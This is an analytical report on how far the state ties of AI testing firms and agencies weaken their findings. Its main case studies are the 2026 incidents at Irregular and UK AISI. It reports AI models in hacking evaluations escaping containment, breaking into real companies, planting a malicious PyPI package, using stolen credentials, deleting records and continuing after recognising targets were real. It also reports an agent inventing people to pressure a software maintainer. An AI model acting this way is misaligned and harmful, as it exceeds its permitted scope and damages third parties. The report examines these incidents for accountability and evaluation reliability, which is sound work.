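# Government ties of the firms and agencies that test AI systems, and how far their findings can be trusted

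## How outside testing of AI works and why an evaluator's government ties matter

A third-party evaluator is an organisation, other than the developer, that tests an AI model or examines a developer's safety practices. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers use evaluators to find out whether a new model could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon, whether it deceives its users, and how well its safeguards resist attack. Governments, insurers and customers rely on the results because few of them can run such tests themselves. Evaluators focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Much of their work is pre-release testing, done before the public can use the model.

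Some evaluators of AI systems are government agencies, and others are often linked to a government through their owners, home countries, paying customers or employees' earlier careers. Any such link is a state tie, and it invites the suspicion that the evaluator's work serves the government. Such suspicions have been raised in both the United States and China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), written for the US Congress, warned that Chinese intelligence exploits software flaws that companies and researchers submit to the state. In September 2026 a Chinese internet regulator, Wang Lihong, accused "some countries" of producing misleading test reports on AI models to discredit foreign rivals, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*.

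### What an evaluator receives, does and publishes

Outside evaluators work under contracts with AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes these contracts as bespoke and confidential, and sorts the access evaluators may get into levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, much as a customer does. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers. White-box access extends to the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. A separate category, "outside-the-box", covers training data, source code, internal documents and "helpful-only" versions of the model, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests.

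Most evaluators get only black-box access. The deepest pilots so far have added some chain of thought, a few non-public documents, helpful-only versions of the model and, in one case, an interview with a staff member. Brundage and colleagues say that early access has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. In its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked developers for the longest continuous period they had given an outside evaluator before release. One answer was "more than three weeks" and another was "more than two".

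The work done in those weeks depends on the risk under study. In a typical test of hacking ability at Irregular, an Israeli firm whose tests led to several AI break-ins in 2026, staff put the model in an isolated computer environment and tell it to carry out a cyberattack, The Indian Express reported. They then assess how well it attacks, or which techniques it tries when the task is impossible. Outside evaluators can also help confirm that a company's internal tests measure what they should, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

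Even an evaluator with no bad motive can get the wrong answer, because testing an AI model is less straightforward than crash-testing a car. OpenAI stresses in its guidance on trustworthy evaluations that a claim about what a model can do is only as strong as the effort that went into drawing the ability out. Much depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and feeds results back to it. Brundage and colleagues add that developers update models halfway through a test, or swap in a weaker version without telling anyone when their servers are overloaded.

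The terms for publishing the results of outside tests vary widely. The options in the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire for developers ranged from letting evaluators publish after release without the company's approval to having the company review the report and publish it itself. OpenAI says that it summarizes outside tests in its system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, and supports evaluators in publishing more after a "confidentiality and accuracy review". Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing in its documents without naming the testers. So the public may see only a paragraph or two about a test, in the developer's words, without knowing the terms under which it was done.

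### Private firms, non-profits and government institutes

The field is small. Irregular is a private company funded by venture capital. METR and Apollo Research began as non-profits, and both have had deeper access than most testers. The best-known government institutes are Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. China also has public testing bodies. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* announced one that will test AI security, assess risks and develop standards.

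Private and non-profit evaluators need developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, while government institutes answer to their ministries. The government institutes have still done useful work. According to Brundage and colleagues, pre-release tests by CAISI and UK AISI found safety problems that developers then fixed.

Brundage and colleagues still want private evaluators to do most of the auditing, under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to recruit and keep specialists, and that no single institution should hold all the power over AI oversight. Some of their co-authors have a conflict of interest because they work at METR and Apollo Research, which could expect to do some of that auditing. This is a fair reason to read the argument carefully, but whether governments have trouble hiring AI specialists doesn't depend on who makes the claim.

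### Five kinds of state tie

A government can be linked to an evaluator in five main ways.

- Ownership: the state owns or runs the evaluator, as the US and British governments run CAISI and UK AISI.
- Jurisdiction: a country's laws and courts can compel the evaluator to act or stay silent, as China's 2021 rules on software flaws forbid people who find a flaw to publish it before the maker has acted.
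- Staff: the evaluator's people have worked for a government or still do, as with a report from the Chinese testing body CAICT whose four authors had affiliations that included two ministries, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.
- Money: the state is a funder or a customer, as when China's industry ministry pays for the discovery of software flaws through research grants, which Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, documented.
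- Control of access: a government body decides who may run the model, as in a 2025 joint exercise of national AI safety institutes, where Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that Singapore and Britain led the testing and found no record of Kenya's institute running a model.

These ties vary greatly in strength. An owner can give orders and replace the management, while a former employer has little influence beyond any sympathy its former staff may feel. Jurisdiction differs from the other ties because every evaluator is subject to some country's laws, so what matters is what those laws can compel it to do.

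### What China's rules on software flaws require

Answering that question requires reading the law itself, and in the best-known case the popular answer is partly wrong. In July 2021 China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry issued rules on "security vulnerabilities in network products", meaning flaws in software or hardware that an attacker could use. Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists them as in force since 1 September 2021. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave a similar account in 2022, saying that the duty covers researchers as well as companies.

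In *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, Duan and Xie (2021), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read the rules more narrowly. They write that the two-day deadline for reporting to the industry ministry applies to the company that provides the product. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* also places that duty on vendors, under Article 7(2). A network operator must verify and repair flaws in its own systems. For other people and organisations, Duan and Xie list reporting flaws to the state's platforms among the activities that the rules encourage.

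People who look for flaws face strict prohibitions. They may not publish a flaw before the provider has acted on it, unless they first assess it jointly with the provider and report to two ministries. During major national events, they may not publish without the police ministry's approval. They may not pass an undisclosed flaw to anyone abroad except the product's provider. Offenders risk fines of up to 100,000 yuan and can lose their business licences.

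The difference between "must report" and "may report" may not matter much in practice. Cary and Del Rosso point out that once a finder tells the provider, the provider has two days to report the flaw to the ministry, so the ministry learns of it anyway. Enforcement may also go further than the text. In 2021, Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it failed to report a flaw in Log4j, logging software that Alibaba does not make. Cary and Del Rosso tentatively take this as a sign that researchers must report too. So although Schneier's sentence misstates the text, it may roughly describe what happens in practice.

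The rules name no intelligence agency as a recipient, but Cary and Del Rosso traced a route by which reports can reach one. The industry ministry shares reports with the national computer emergency team, which gives partner organisations access to its own database. One partner is Beijing ITSEC, nominally an evaluation centre, which Cary and Del Rosso identify as an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. One of the two researchers told The World (2024) that this was like the United States requiring every company and researcher to report flaws to CISA, its civilian cybersecurity agency, and then telling the CIA and the NSA to become partners in CISA's database.

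It is harder to establish how far Chinese intelligence uses the flaws it gets this way. The commission states flatly that the Ministry of State Security exploits submitted flaws. Cary and Del Rosso cite 2017 work by the security firm Recorded Future, which found signs that the operators of a database under the ministry held back critical flaws for use in hacking. They also cite Microsoft, which saw Chinese groups use more previously unknown flaws after the rules came in and called a connection likely. Cary and Del Rosso concede that less than a year of data does not make a trend. It is well documented how the flaws reach Chinese intelligence, and reasonable to infer that it uses them.

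China's reporting deadline runs from the discovery of a flaw. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets a 24-hour deadline only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, while disclosure in the United States remains largely voluntary, as The Tribune's *What the PHP flaws tell us about China's cyber defence environment* observed in November 2026.

These rules cover flaws in network products, and Duan and Xie's summary does not mention judgments about how dangerous an AI model is. The rules would affect an AI evaluator if a test of a model's hacking ability turned up a flaw in a real product. On Duan and Xie's reading, a Chinese evaluator in that position could not lawfully disclose the unpublished flaw to a foreign AI company that had commissioned the test, unless that company also made the flawed product.

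### Slanted, suppressed and leaked

People who distrust an evaluator's government ties may be worried about any of three things, and people debating those ties tend to switch between them without saying so.

An evaluator can produce a slanted finding, one that differs from what an even-handed test would have shown, without falsifying data. OpenAI warns that a standardised harness can understate a model's abilities when it leaves out features that help the model with the task. An evaluator that wanted a model to look harmless could therefore choose a poor harness, allow a small budget, and report the score truthfully. It could use the same method to make a rival country's model look less capable than it is. The remedy is to publish the set-up in enough detail for a second evaluator, preferably one with different ties, to replicate the test and see whether the result holds.

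Suppression happens after a test is run, when someone withholds the result or removes parts of it before publication. Replication helps little, because outsiders don't know there is anything to replicate. Brundage and colleagues complain that outsiders relying on public information often cannot tell whether a company has softened or withheld a negative finding. A state can also suppress findings through secrecy law or a publication ban like China's. It helps to fix the evaluator's right to publish in the contract before anyone knows the result, and to keep a public record that the test took place.

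Even if an evaluator tests honestly and well and publishes in full, the model or sensitive details may still leak to someone who should not have them. Evaluators often hold more dangerous material than the public gets. OpenAI, describing two incidents at outside testing partners, said that its models had been running with reduced safeguards. A working method for defeating a model's safeguards is also dangerous in itself, as is an unpublished software flaw. The remedy is to limit what leaves the developer's control. For example, Brundage and colleagues suggest having part of the evaluator's team read sensitive documents on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

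The main concern with China's rules is that an evaluator's findings could leak, and a lesser one is that they could be suppressed. The rules give nobody a reason to report that a dangerous model is safe, so they are not grounds for disbelieving a Chinese test result. The remedies for leaks and suppression can also conflict. Publishing everything would end suppression, but it would give attackers whatever the evaluator had found.

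### How much possible capture weakens a report

Slant is the easiest of these worries to quantify. The extreme case is a captured evaluator, whose report follows an outside interest whatever the tests show. Readers usually can't tell whether an evaluator is captured, but they can ask how much its report is still worth given some chance of capture.

The likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the report carries no information about the claim. A reader multiplies the odds they gave the claim beforehand by the ratio to get their new odds.

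Suppose a model is either safe or unsafe, and an evaluator calls it one or the other. An honest evaluator is right 90% of the time in both cases, while a captured one always says "safe". The chance of capture is the same whether the model is safe or not. The percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured capture rates among AI evaluators.

If there is no chance that the evaluator has been captured, a safe model gets a "safe" report 90% of the time, and an unsafe model mistakenly gets one 10% of the time. A "safe" report is therefore 9 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one (0.90 / 0.10 = 9).

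If the chance of capture is 10%, a safe model gets a "safe" report from an honest evaluator with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and from a captured one with probability 0.1, for a total of 0.91. For an unsafe model the total is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19, so the ratio falls to 0.91 / 0.19, or about 4.8. If the chance of capture is 30%, the totals are 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.93 and 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.37, and the ratio is about 2.5.

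| Chance of capture | "Safe" report if the model is safe | "Safe" report if it is unsafe | Ratio of a "safe" report | Ratio of an "unsafe" report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 9 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.19 | 4.8 | 9 |
| 30% | 0.93 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 9 |

A reader who began at even odds would be 90% confident that the model is safe in the first row, 83% in the second and 72% in the third. The ratio falls fastest when the chance of capture is low. A 10% chance cuts it by almost half, because false "safe" reports were rare to begin with and the chance of capture nearly doubles them.

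The risk of capture doesn't weaken an "unsafe" report as evidence, because only an honest evaluator would issue one. At a 30% chance of capture, the calculation is (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.1), and the 0.7 cancels to leave 9. This matches the common intuition that people are most believable when they speak against their own side's interest.

Before discounting a finding, a reader has to work out which verdict the government in question would want. CAISI tests Chinese models, and Wang's complaint was in effect that a government can gain from making a rival's models look bad. If a captured evaluator always says "unsafe", the last two columns swap, so the figure for an alarming report drops to 4.8 or 2.5 and the figure for a reassuring one stays at 9.

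The weakest assumption is that capture is equally likely for safe and unsafe models, because someone with a dangerous model has more reason to pressure the evaluator. If capture happened 30% of the time with unsafe models and never with safe ones, the ratio for a "safe" report would be 0.90 / 0.37, or 2.4, and the ratio for an "unsafe" report would fall to 0.63 / 0.10, or 6.3.

Suppressing unfavorable reports can do similar harm even when no evaluator is captured. Suppose a developer commissions three honest evaluators, whose mistakes are independent of one another, and publishes a single "safe" report if it gets any. It will get at least one 99.9% of the time if the model is safe and 27.1% of the time if the model is unsafe. The published report is therefore about 3.7 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, though a reader unaware of the other evaluations would take that ratio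 to be 9.

### Why the source is no refutation, and why it still counts

Under the original assumptions, the ratio for a "safe" report never falls below 1, even when capture is certain. At a ratio of 1, the report gives the reader no reason to change their estimate of the model's safety. Suspicion of the evaluator therefore doesn't justify treating its "safe" report as evidence that the model is dangerous.

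Rejecting a claim solely because of its source is the genetic fallacy. A model's abilities are the same no matter who pays the evaluator. Cary and Del Rosso state that a bureau of the Ministry of State Security spent twenty years getting early access to software flaws, citing Adam Kozy, a security firm founder who used to work for the FBI. A reader in Beijing who dismissed this as the word of an American agent would make the same mistake as an American reader who rejected a Chinese laboratory's result on sight. In both cases, it is sensible to look for support that doesn't depend on the source. Recorded Future's study of the database provides some for the ministry's conduct.

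Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a reader who doubts a test result can repeat the test, given enough computing power. If three groups with opposed interests get the same result, it hardly matters which of them got it first.

Pre-release tests of closed models are seldom like that. The reader has no access to the model, may not know the harness, and often sees only a summary. The reader therefore has to rely on the evaluator's word, which makes the evaluator's reliability part of the evidence, as the table shows. A government tie can reasonably raise the reader's estimate of the chance that the evaluator has been captured. How much depends on the tie, what the government stands to gain, and how the evaluator has behaved before.

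An institution that takes part in a test may still be unable to check it. Kenya's AI safety institute built tasks on fraud and phishing for the 2025 joint exercise and translated test data into Kiswahili, and its staff co-wrote the report. Adan and colleagues point out that the record does not show whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation on its own.

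## An Israeli testing firm and the AI break-ins of 2026

Irregular is a small Israeli company that tests AI models for several leading American developers. Both founders served in Israeli military intelligence. In the summer of 2026, Irregular's customers began to disclose that models had broken into real companies' computers during its tests. Most of what went wrong has simpler explanations than the founders' intelligence background.

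### The company and its customers

Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher at IBM, and Omer Nevo, who had worked at Google, founded Irregular in 2023 as Pattern Labs, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Calcalist's *The Israeli startup testing the limits of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's models* reports that they offered AI companies free help at first, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed its agreement with Irregular himself. The firm became profitable in 2025.

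In September of that year Irregular announced about $80 million in funding. Two American venture capital firms, Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, led the investment. Swish Ventures, an Israeli fund, also invested, as did Assaf Rappaport, the head of Wiz, and Ofir Ehrlich, the head of Eon. Globes, citing CNBC, reported that Irregular was valued at $450 million. None of the named investors is a government. Rappaport's investment creates a minor commercial tie to Google, which bought Wiz and is also one of Irregular's customers.

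By late 2025, Irregular was earning millions of dollars a year, mostly from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Ynetnews' *Meet the gatekeepers of AI*. Some of the rest came from the British government and the European Union. Calcalist describes the government work as building infrastructure for testing how AI models behave under attack. The Israeli press names only European state customers. The firm has offices in Israel and the United States, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), so it presumably has to obey the courts of both countries.

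Lahav served in Unit 81, which develops technology for Israeli military intelligence, and Nevo in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications and carries out cyber operations. Military service is compulsory for most Jewish Israelis, and the army steers technically gifted recruits towards units like these. Israeli security firms usually have such veterans, so their presence is weak evidence of whom this firm works for now.

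But Nevo served for 12 years, several times the compulsory term, and headed cyber teams, so conscription doesn't explain all of his service. He then founded and sold a startup, and led research on forest fires at Google. It is reasonable to suppose that he still has friends in the intelligence world and some sympathy for it, but nothing in his career shows that he still takes orders from it.

### How the tests reached real companies

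The tests that went wrong were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The developers had removed the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do without them. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but the test machines were online by mistake, and a few models attacked real systems.

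Another accident led to the discovery. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Irregular was not involved in that test. Two days later, Anthropic began to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports on 141,006 runs in which Anthropic's model, Claude, could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents across six runs, all in Irregular's environments.

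In the most damaging incident, Irregular had given its fictional company a name that matched a real web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

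In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The July search had missed a batch of transcripts, which staff found while collecting material for an independent investigation by METR, the non-profit evaluator. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, a detail missing from the July report.

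Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case on 29 July. An OpenAI model had attacked a real website that shared its name with a fictional target, and had found and used credentials for the site. Meta also learned of its case from Irregular, but has said much less. The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* quotes Meta as saying only that the breach resembled those at other companies and that a full retrospective would follow. Google disclosed its case in mid-September. Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) reports that Google's models stopped once they detected that they were breaching a real website, although The Indian Express reported that they had hacked three companies.

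Irregular ran the environments, but its customers share the blame. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that there was no internet access and set no limits on where to look for the hidden information. Both companies could have checked the connection beforehand or watched the runs as they happened. Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its big security drive that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially outside ones.

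Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reported that Lahav, speaking at a conference in November, blamed human error and time pressure and said the fix took place "during the same day where everything happened". That can only mean the day someone found the fault, because Anthropic's first known incident dates from January and it discovered the problem in July.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the models' behavior. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that their surroundings were simulated. In September it said that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, changing the evidence to make the surroundings look more real. The model acknowledged a greater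 risk of harm but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic now describes this as biased reasoning and recklessness. Woodward and Rogoyski, in *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions*, object that a similar phrase, "motivated reasoning", implies intent and may mislead people. Their objection to the wording is fair, but it doesn't cast doubt on the experiment. The revised account is also worse for Anthropic than the first, and a company has little reason to invent a finding against its own product.

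### Irregular's account and its critics

On 7 August a spokesperson for Irregular refused to say whether the fault had affected any other customers (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Later that month the firm published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which deals mainly with the name clash. Irregular wrote that engineers had looked for real companies with the fictional name but missed one whose domain was not widely known. Models attacked the real site "in a handful of cases", which Irregular put at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. These attacks usually came hundreds of steps into a run and were hard to spot in logs full of simulated ones.

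Irregular wrote that its customers' disclosures all concerned "the same underlying issue" and were "not materially separate incidents". It had switched off the evaluation, notified the affected parties and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

Security experts criticised Irregular's postmortem. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey and co-author of the complaint about Anthropic's vocabulary, gave the most detailed criticism in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. Irregular gave no dates for the incidents, did not name anyone responsible for the fixes and offered no way to verify improvements.

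It also did not give the total number of incidents, which can't be worked out from the rate alone. A rate below 1 in 10,000 would allow up to nine incidents if Irregular had run 100,000 of these simulations, and up to 99 if it had run a million.

Woodward also noticed that Irregular gave three different reasons for the name clash: its staff had made an oversight, the domain was obscure, and new domains keep appearing after a test has been written. He argued that re-checking names before each run, one of the promised remedies, would directly address only the last reason. His criticism seems a little harsh, since a second check might catch what the first missed.

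Other parts of the criticism go too far. The Record complained that Irregular did not say whether it had notified the affected third parties, but Irregular says so twice in its post. Woodward saw a contradiction between "the same underlying issue" and a later remark about many different incidents at multiple organisations. That remark could easily refer to accidents at other organisations, such as OpenAI's at Hugging Face. He is right, however, that a shared cause does not make several break-ins a single incident.

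His main objection is also nearly right, except that readers can check some of Irregular's statements against its customers' reports. The rate looks plausible. Six runs out of Anthropic's 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, though Anthropic doesn't say how many of those runs took place at Irregular.

Irregular's claim that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario" is much harder to support, because Anthropic states that each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario. Perhaps Irregular meant only the name clash, which also caused OpenAI's case. If so, its account leaves out the PyPI upload and the scan of 9,000 targets. Irregular says it will focus mainly on one previously disclosed incident, but it doesn't describe Anthropic's other two.

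The timing presents a similar problem. In the summary at the top of its post, Irregular says it waited until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, but further down it writes "some of the relevant parties". Google's disclosure followed in September. Irregular may not have known about Google's case when it wrote the post, but anyone who trusted the summary would have thought the list of customers was complete.

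Another passage looks like deference to customers. Irregular wrote that the name-clash incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because most frontier models could have broken into such a poorly protected site. Yet Anthropic had already reported that Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and never stopped because of it. In September Anthropic called this reckless. Developers hire Irregular to notice this kind of dangerous behaviour. Irregular may have been thinking only of hacking skill and worded the sentence loosely, but its customers would also have welcomed that wording.

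### A government institute's report on its own accident

The British government's institute, UK AISI, had an accident in the same month and published a far more detailed account. According to its *Incident Report*, the security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. An agent running on Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI stopped the tests within about an hour and found no resulting real-world harm.

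| | Irregular | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| First discovery | A customer's review | Its own security alert |
| Models named | None | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Share of runs affected | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 10 of 122 |
| Number of unsanctioned actions | Not given | 19 |
| Dates of the activity | Not given | 25 to 28 July 2026 |
| Outside review | None mentioned | Planned with METR |

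The shares of affected runs don't show which tester was more careless, because UK AISI counted every action beyond the permitted scope in one difficult exercise with the internet deliberately switched on, while Irregular averaged over a very large number of simulations. More importantly, UK AISI, unlike Irregular, gave both the number of actions and the number of runs. It also broke them down by model. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2 in 35 runs.

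UK AISI was fairly frank about its mistakes. It had routinely allowed internet access and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was watching the runs live. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to think that the task had no permitted solution, and the agents had no specific instructions against misusing the internet. The full 35-page technical report lists five possible contributing factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

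UK AISI has an interest too, since its job is to find dangers in AI models and it gains from a dramatic example. It described the episode as precisely the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover. It was also slower than Irregular to tell OpenAI, doing so on 3 August, six days after its alert, while Irregular did so two days after hearing from Anthropic.

Still, UK AISI is part of a government, a much stronger tie than a founder's old job, and its report is easier for outsiders to check. Two cases are too few for a general rule, but they count against assuming that the tester closer to a state will be more secretive. UK AISI has no paying customers to lose, which may have affected its openness more than its government tie did.

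### What the developers disclosed about Irregular

According to Globes, Irregular says its work has influenced the testing of OpenAI's GPT-4, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 and of Anthropic's Claude 4, and has reached Google DeepMind. Anthropic's July report and OpenAI's August report on the break-ins both name Irregular and describe it as an outside partner, but neither covers its ownership, its founders' backgrounds, how much it is paid or whether its contract lets it publish. When Anthropic summarised the fourth incident in September, it referred only to the same evaluation partner as before, and SecurityWeek identified the partner as Irregular.

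Newspaper profiles are therefore the main public source on Irregular's ties, and they depend heavily on what the founders chose to tell reporters. The founders seem to have been open about their military service, which is to their credit. But readers shouldn't have to rely on a business profile for this, and some proposed rules would require evaluators to disclose such ties themselves.

### Israel, effective altruism and money

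Brian Chau, whom the podcast Infinite Loops introduced as the founder of the investigative journalism site Effort News, has criticized Irregular. He and his outlet object to its links to Israel, its alleged links to effective altruism and its commercial incentives. Each complaint could be right or wrong independently of the others. In statements to The Record, Calcalist and Globes, Irregular has discussed the test set-up and its customers but left most of these complaints unanswered.

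Irregular's links to Israel are its founders' past service, an office in Tel Aviv and some Israeli investors. These tie the firm to Israel through its staff and jurisdiction, but it has no known ownership or financial tie to the Israeli state. The links are reason to ask what Israeli law could make the firm hand over, and whether anyone there still has duties to a military unit. The same questions would apply to an American testing firm founded by National Security Agency veterans, or to a Chinese firm whose founders had worked for a ministry.

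The evidence of a tie to effective altruism is thinner. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members regard advanced AI as a grave danger. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to the movement, recommended a grant of $139,228 to Effective Altruism Israel for a pilot programme to develop talent in information security. That subject is close to Irregular's business, but the foundation's description of the grant mentions neither Irregular nor its founders. Establishing a tie would require evidence that the programme's money or graduates reached the firm.

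Even then, the tie wouldn't obviously explain Irregular's conduct. Funders who fear AI would presumably welcome alarming results, but Irregular played down the break-ins, and Lahav said at the November conference that the chance of human extinction by the end of the decade was "very close to zero". One remark by a chief executive under pressure doesn't settle what he believes, but it is an odd thing for someone to say if he is supposedly serving people who fear the chance is much higher.

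The complaint about money is the best supported. Irregular earns most of its revenue from the companies whose models it tests. Nevo told Ynetnews that fewer than 20 organisations in the world were interested in the problems it works on, so losing even one big customer would hurt the firm. He also told Globes that Irregular helps train its customers' models to be safer. If it then tests the same models, it is partly evaluating its own work.

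Customers preparing to launch a product would like a reassuring result, but Irregular also sells protection against AI attacks, so it benefits when people are alarmed. Nobody has published evidence that it altered a test result for either reason. Its dependence on customers is easier to see in its account of the break-ins, which it timed around its customers' disclosures and wrote without naming them.

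Irregular doesn't seem to have lost much business over the break-ins. Nevo said it had lost no customers and its relationships with them had become stronger. He has an interest in saying so, but Calcalist found in August that none of the three companies then involved had announced any change. Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly thanked Irregular for its help. Developers need testers with rare skills, and they may also have judged that the mistake was partly their own.

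### What evidence of state influence would look like

Even if Israeli intelligence had influence over Irregular, the break-ins would be poor evidence of it. The victims included a company with an obscure web domain, whoever happened to install a package, and a target that a model found by scanning thousands of addresses. It is hard to see what Israel would gain from any of them. An intelligence service with secret access to unreleased models would also want to avoid the attention that break-ins attract.

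Testers with no Israeli tie had comparable accidents within weeks. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and UK AISI's agents targeted a stranger's software project. We can learn a good deal from Irregular's break-ins about how it secured its tests, but they are almost no evidence that a state controls the firm, since such accidents are about as likely either way.

Irregular's silence is not much more informative on that point. The Record raised the possibility that the incidents broke computer misuse or data protection laws, and lawyers tend to advise firms in that position to say little. Irregular also has to keep the secrets of customers who compete with one another. These are ordinary reasons for secrecy, but they don't make its account any more reliable, because an outsider can't tell which facts the firm left out.

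If the suspicion is that the firm slants its findings, better evidence would be another evaluator repeating its tests and finding that the firm's results consistently differed in a way that suited Israel. It is not clear what that difference would be, because Israel has no obvious stake in whether an American model scores high or low for hacking.

A leak is the more plausible worry, given what Irregular's staff handle. Signs of a leak to the state might include:

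- logs of test transcripts or credentials going to someone outside the firm and its customers;
- an Israeli agency using an attack method that had appeared only in an unpublished test;
- a contract or legal order requiring the firm to share what it finds;
- an employee who tests models while holding a current post in an intelligence unit.

The developers have reported nothing of this kind, and neither have The Record, Bloomberg, Calcalist or Globes in their coverage of the break-ins. This lowers the probability only somewhat, because the developers' transcripts record what the models did and would not show an employee passing on the results afterwards.

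METR's investigation may help with other questions. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and gives it access to a wide range of transcripts and to Anthropic's employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. Anthropic describes the agreement as covering Anthropic's side of the affair. An investigator looking for a leak would also need Irregular's records.

The known failures have ordinary explanations. The open connection and the name clash were errors, and time pressure made them more likely. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to finish a round of tests, according to Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*. Irregular's dependence on its customers explains the timing of its report and probably some of its tone. The number of incidents is missing because it has been kept secret, whatever the motive.

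It is still surprising that the fault went unnoticed for so long, across several scenarios and customers. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures". Carelessness is enough to explain the lapse, especially since the customers also missed it, even though they had their own reasons to check.

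The remedies so far have been technical. Semafor reported that Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and resumed them under new conditions. Testers should keep the internet off by default, check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and confirm that the task can be solved. They should also tell the model what it must not touch and monitor each run live. None of these conditions concerns a tester's owners, nationality or staff. They would probably have prevented the break-ins, but they would not stop an employee from passing a test result to a government.

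## The US government's tests of Chinese models

CAISI belongs to the US government, which is a much stronger state tie than any Irregular is known to have. It tests the products of the government's main rival, and the cabinet secretary above it has said publicly which result he likes. Its measurements still agree fairly well with those of outsiders, and there is more reason for concern about what it has stopped publishing.

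### A testing body in a trade department

The Biden administration set CAISI up as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* noted that its main work stayed much the same. It still tested models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses and was the industry's main contact in government. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to the Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*, President Trump had signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. The reports on the Chinese DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models all came out under the name CAISI.

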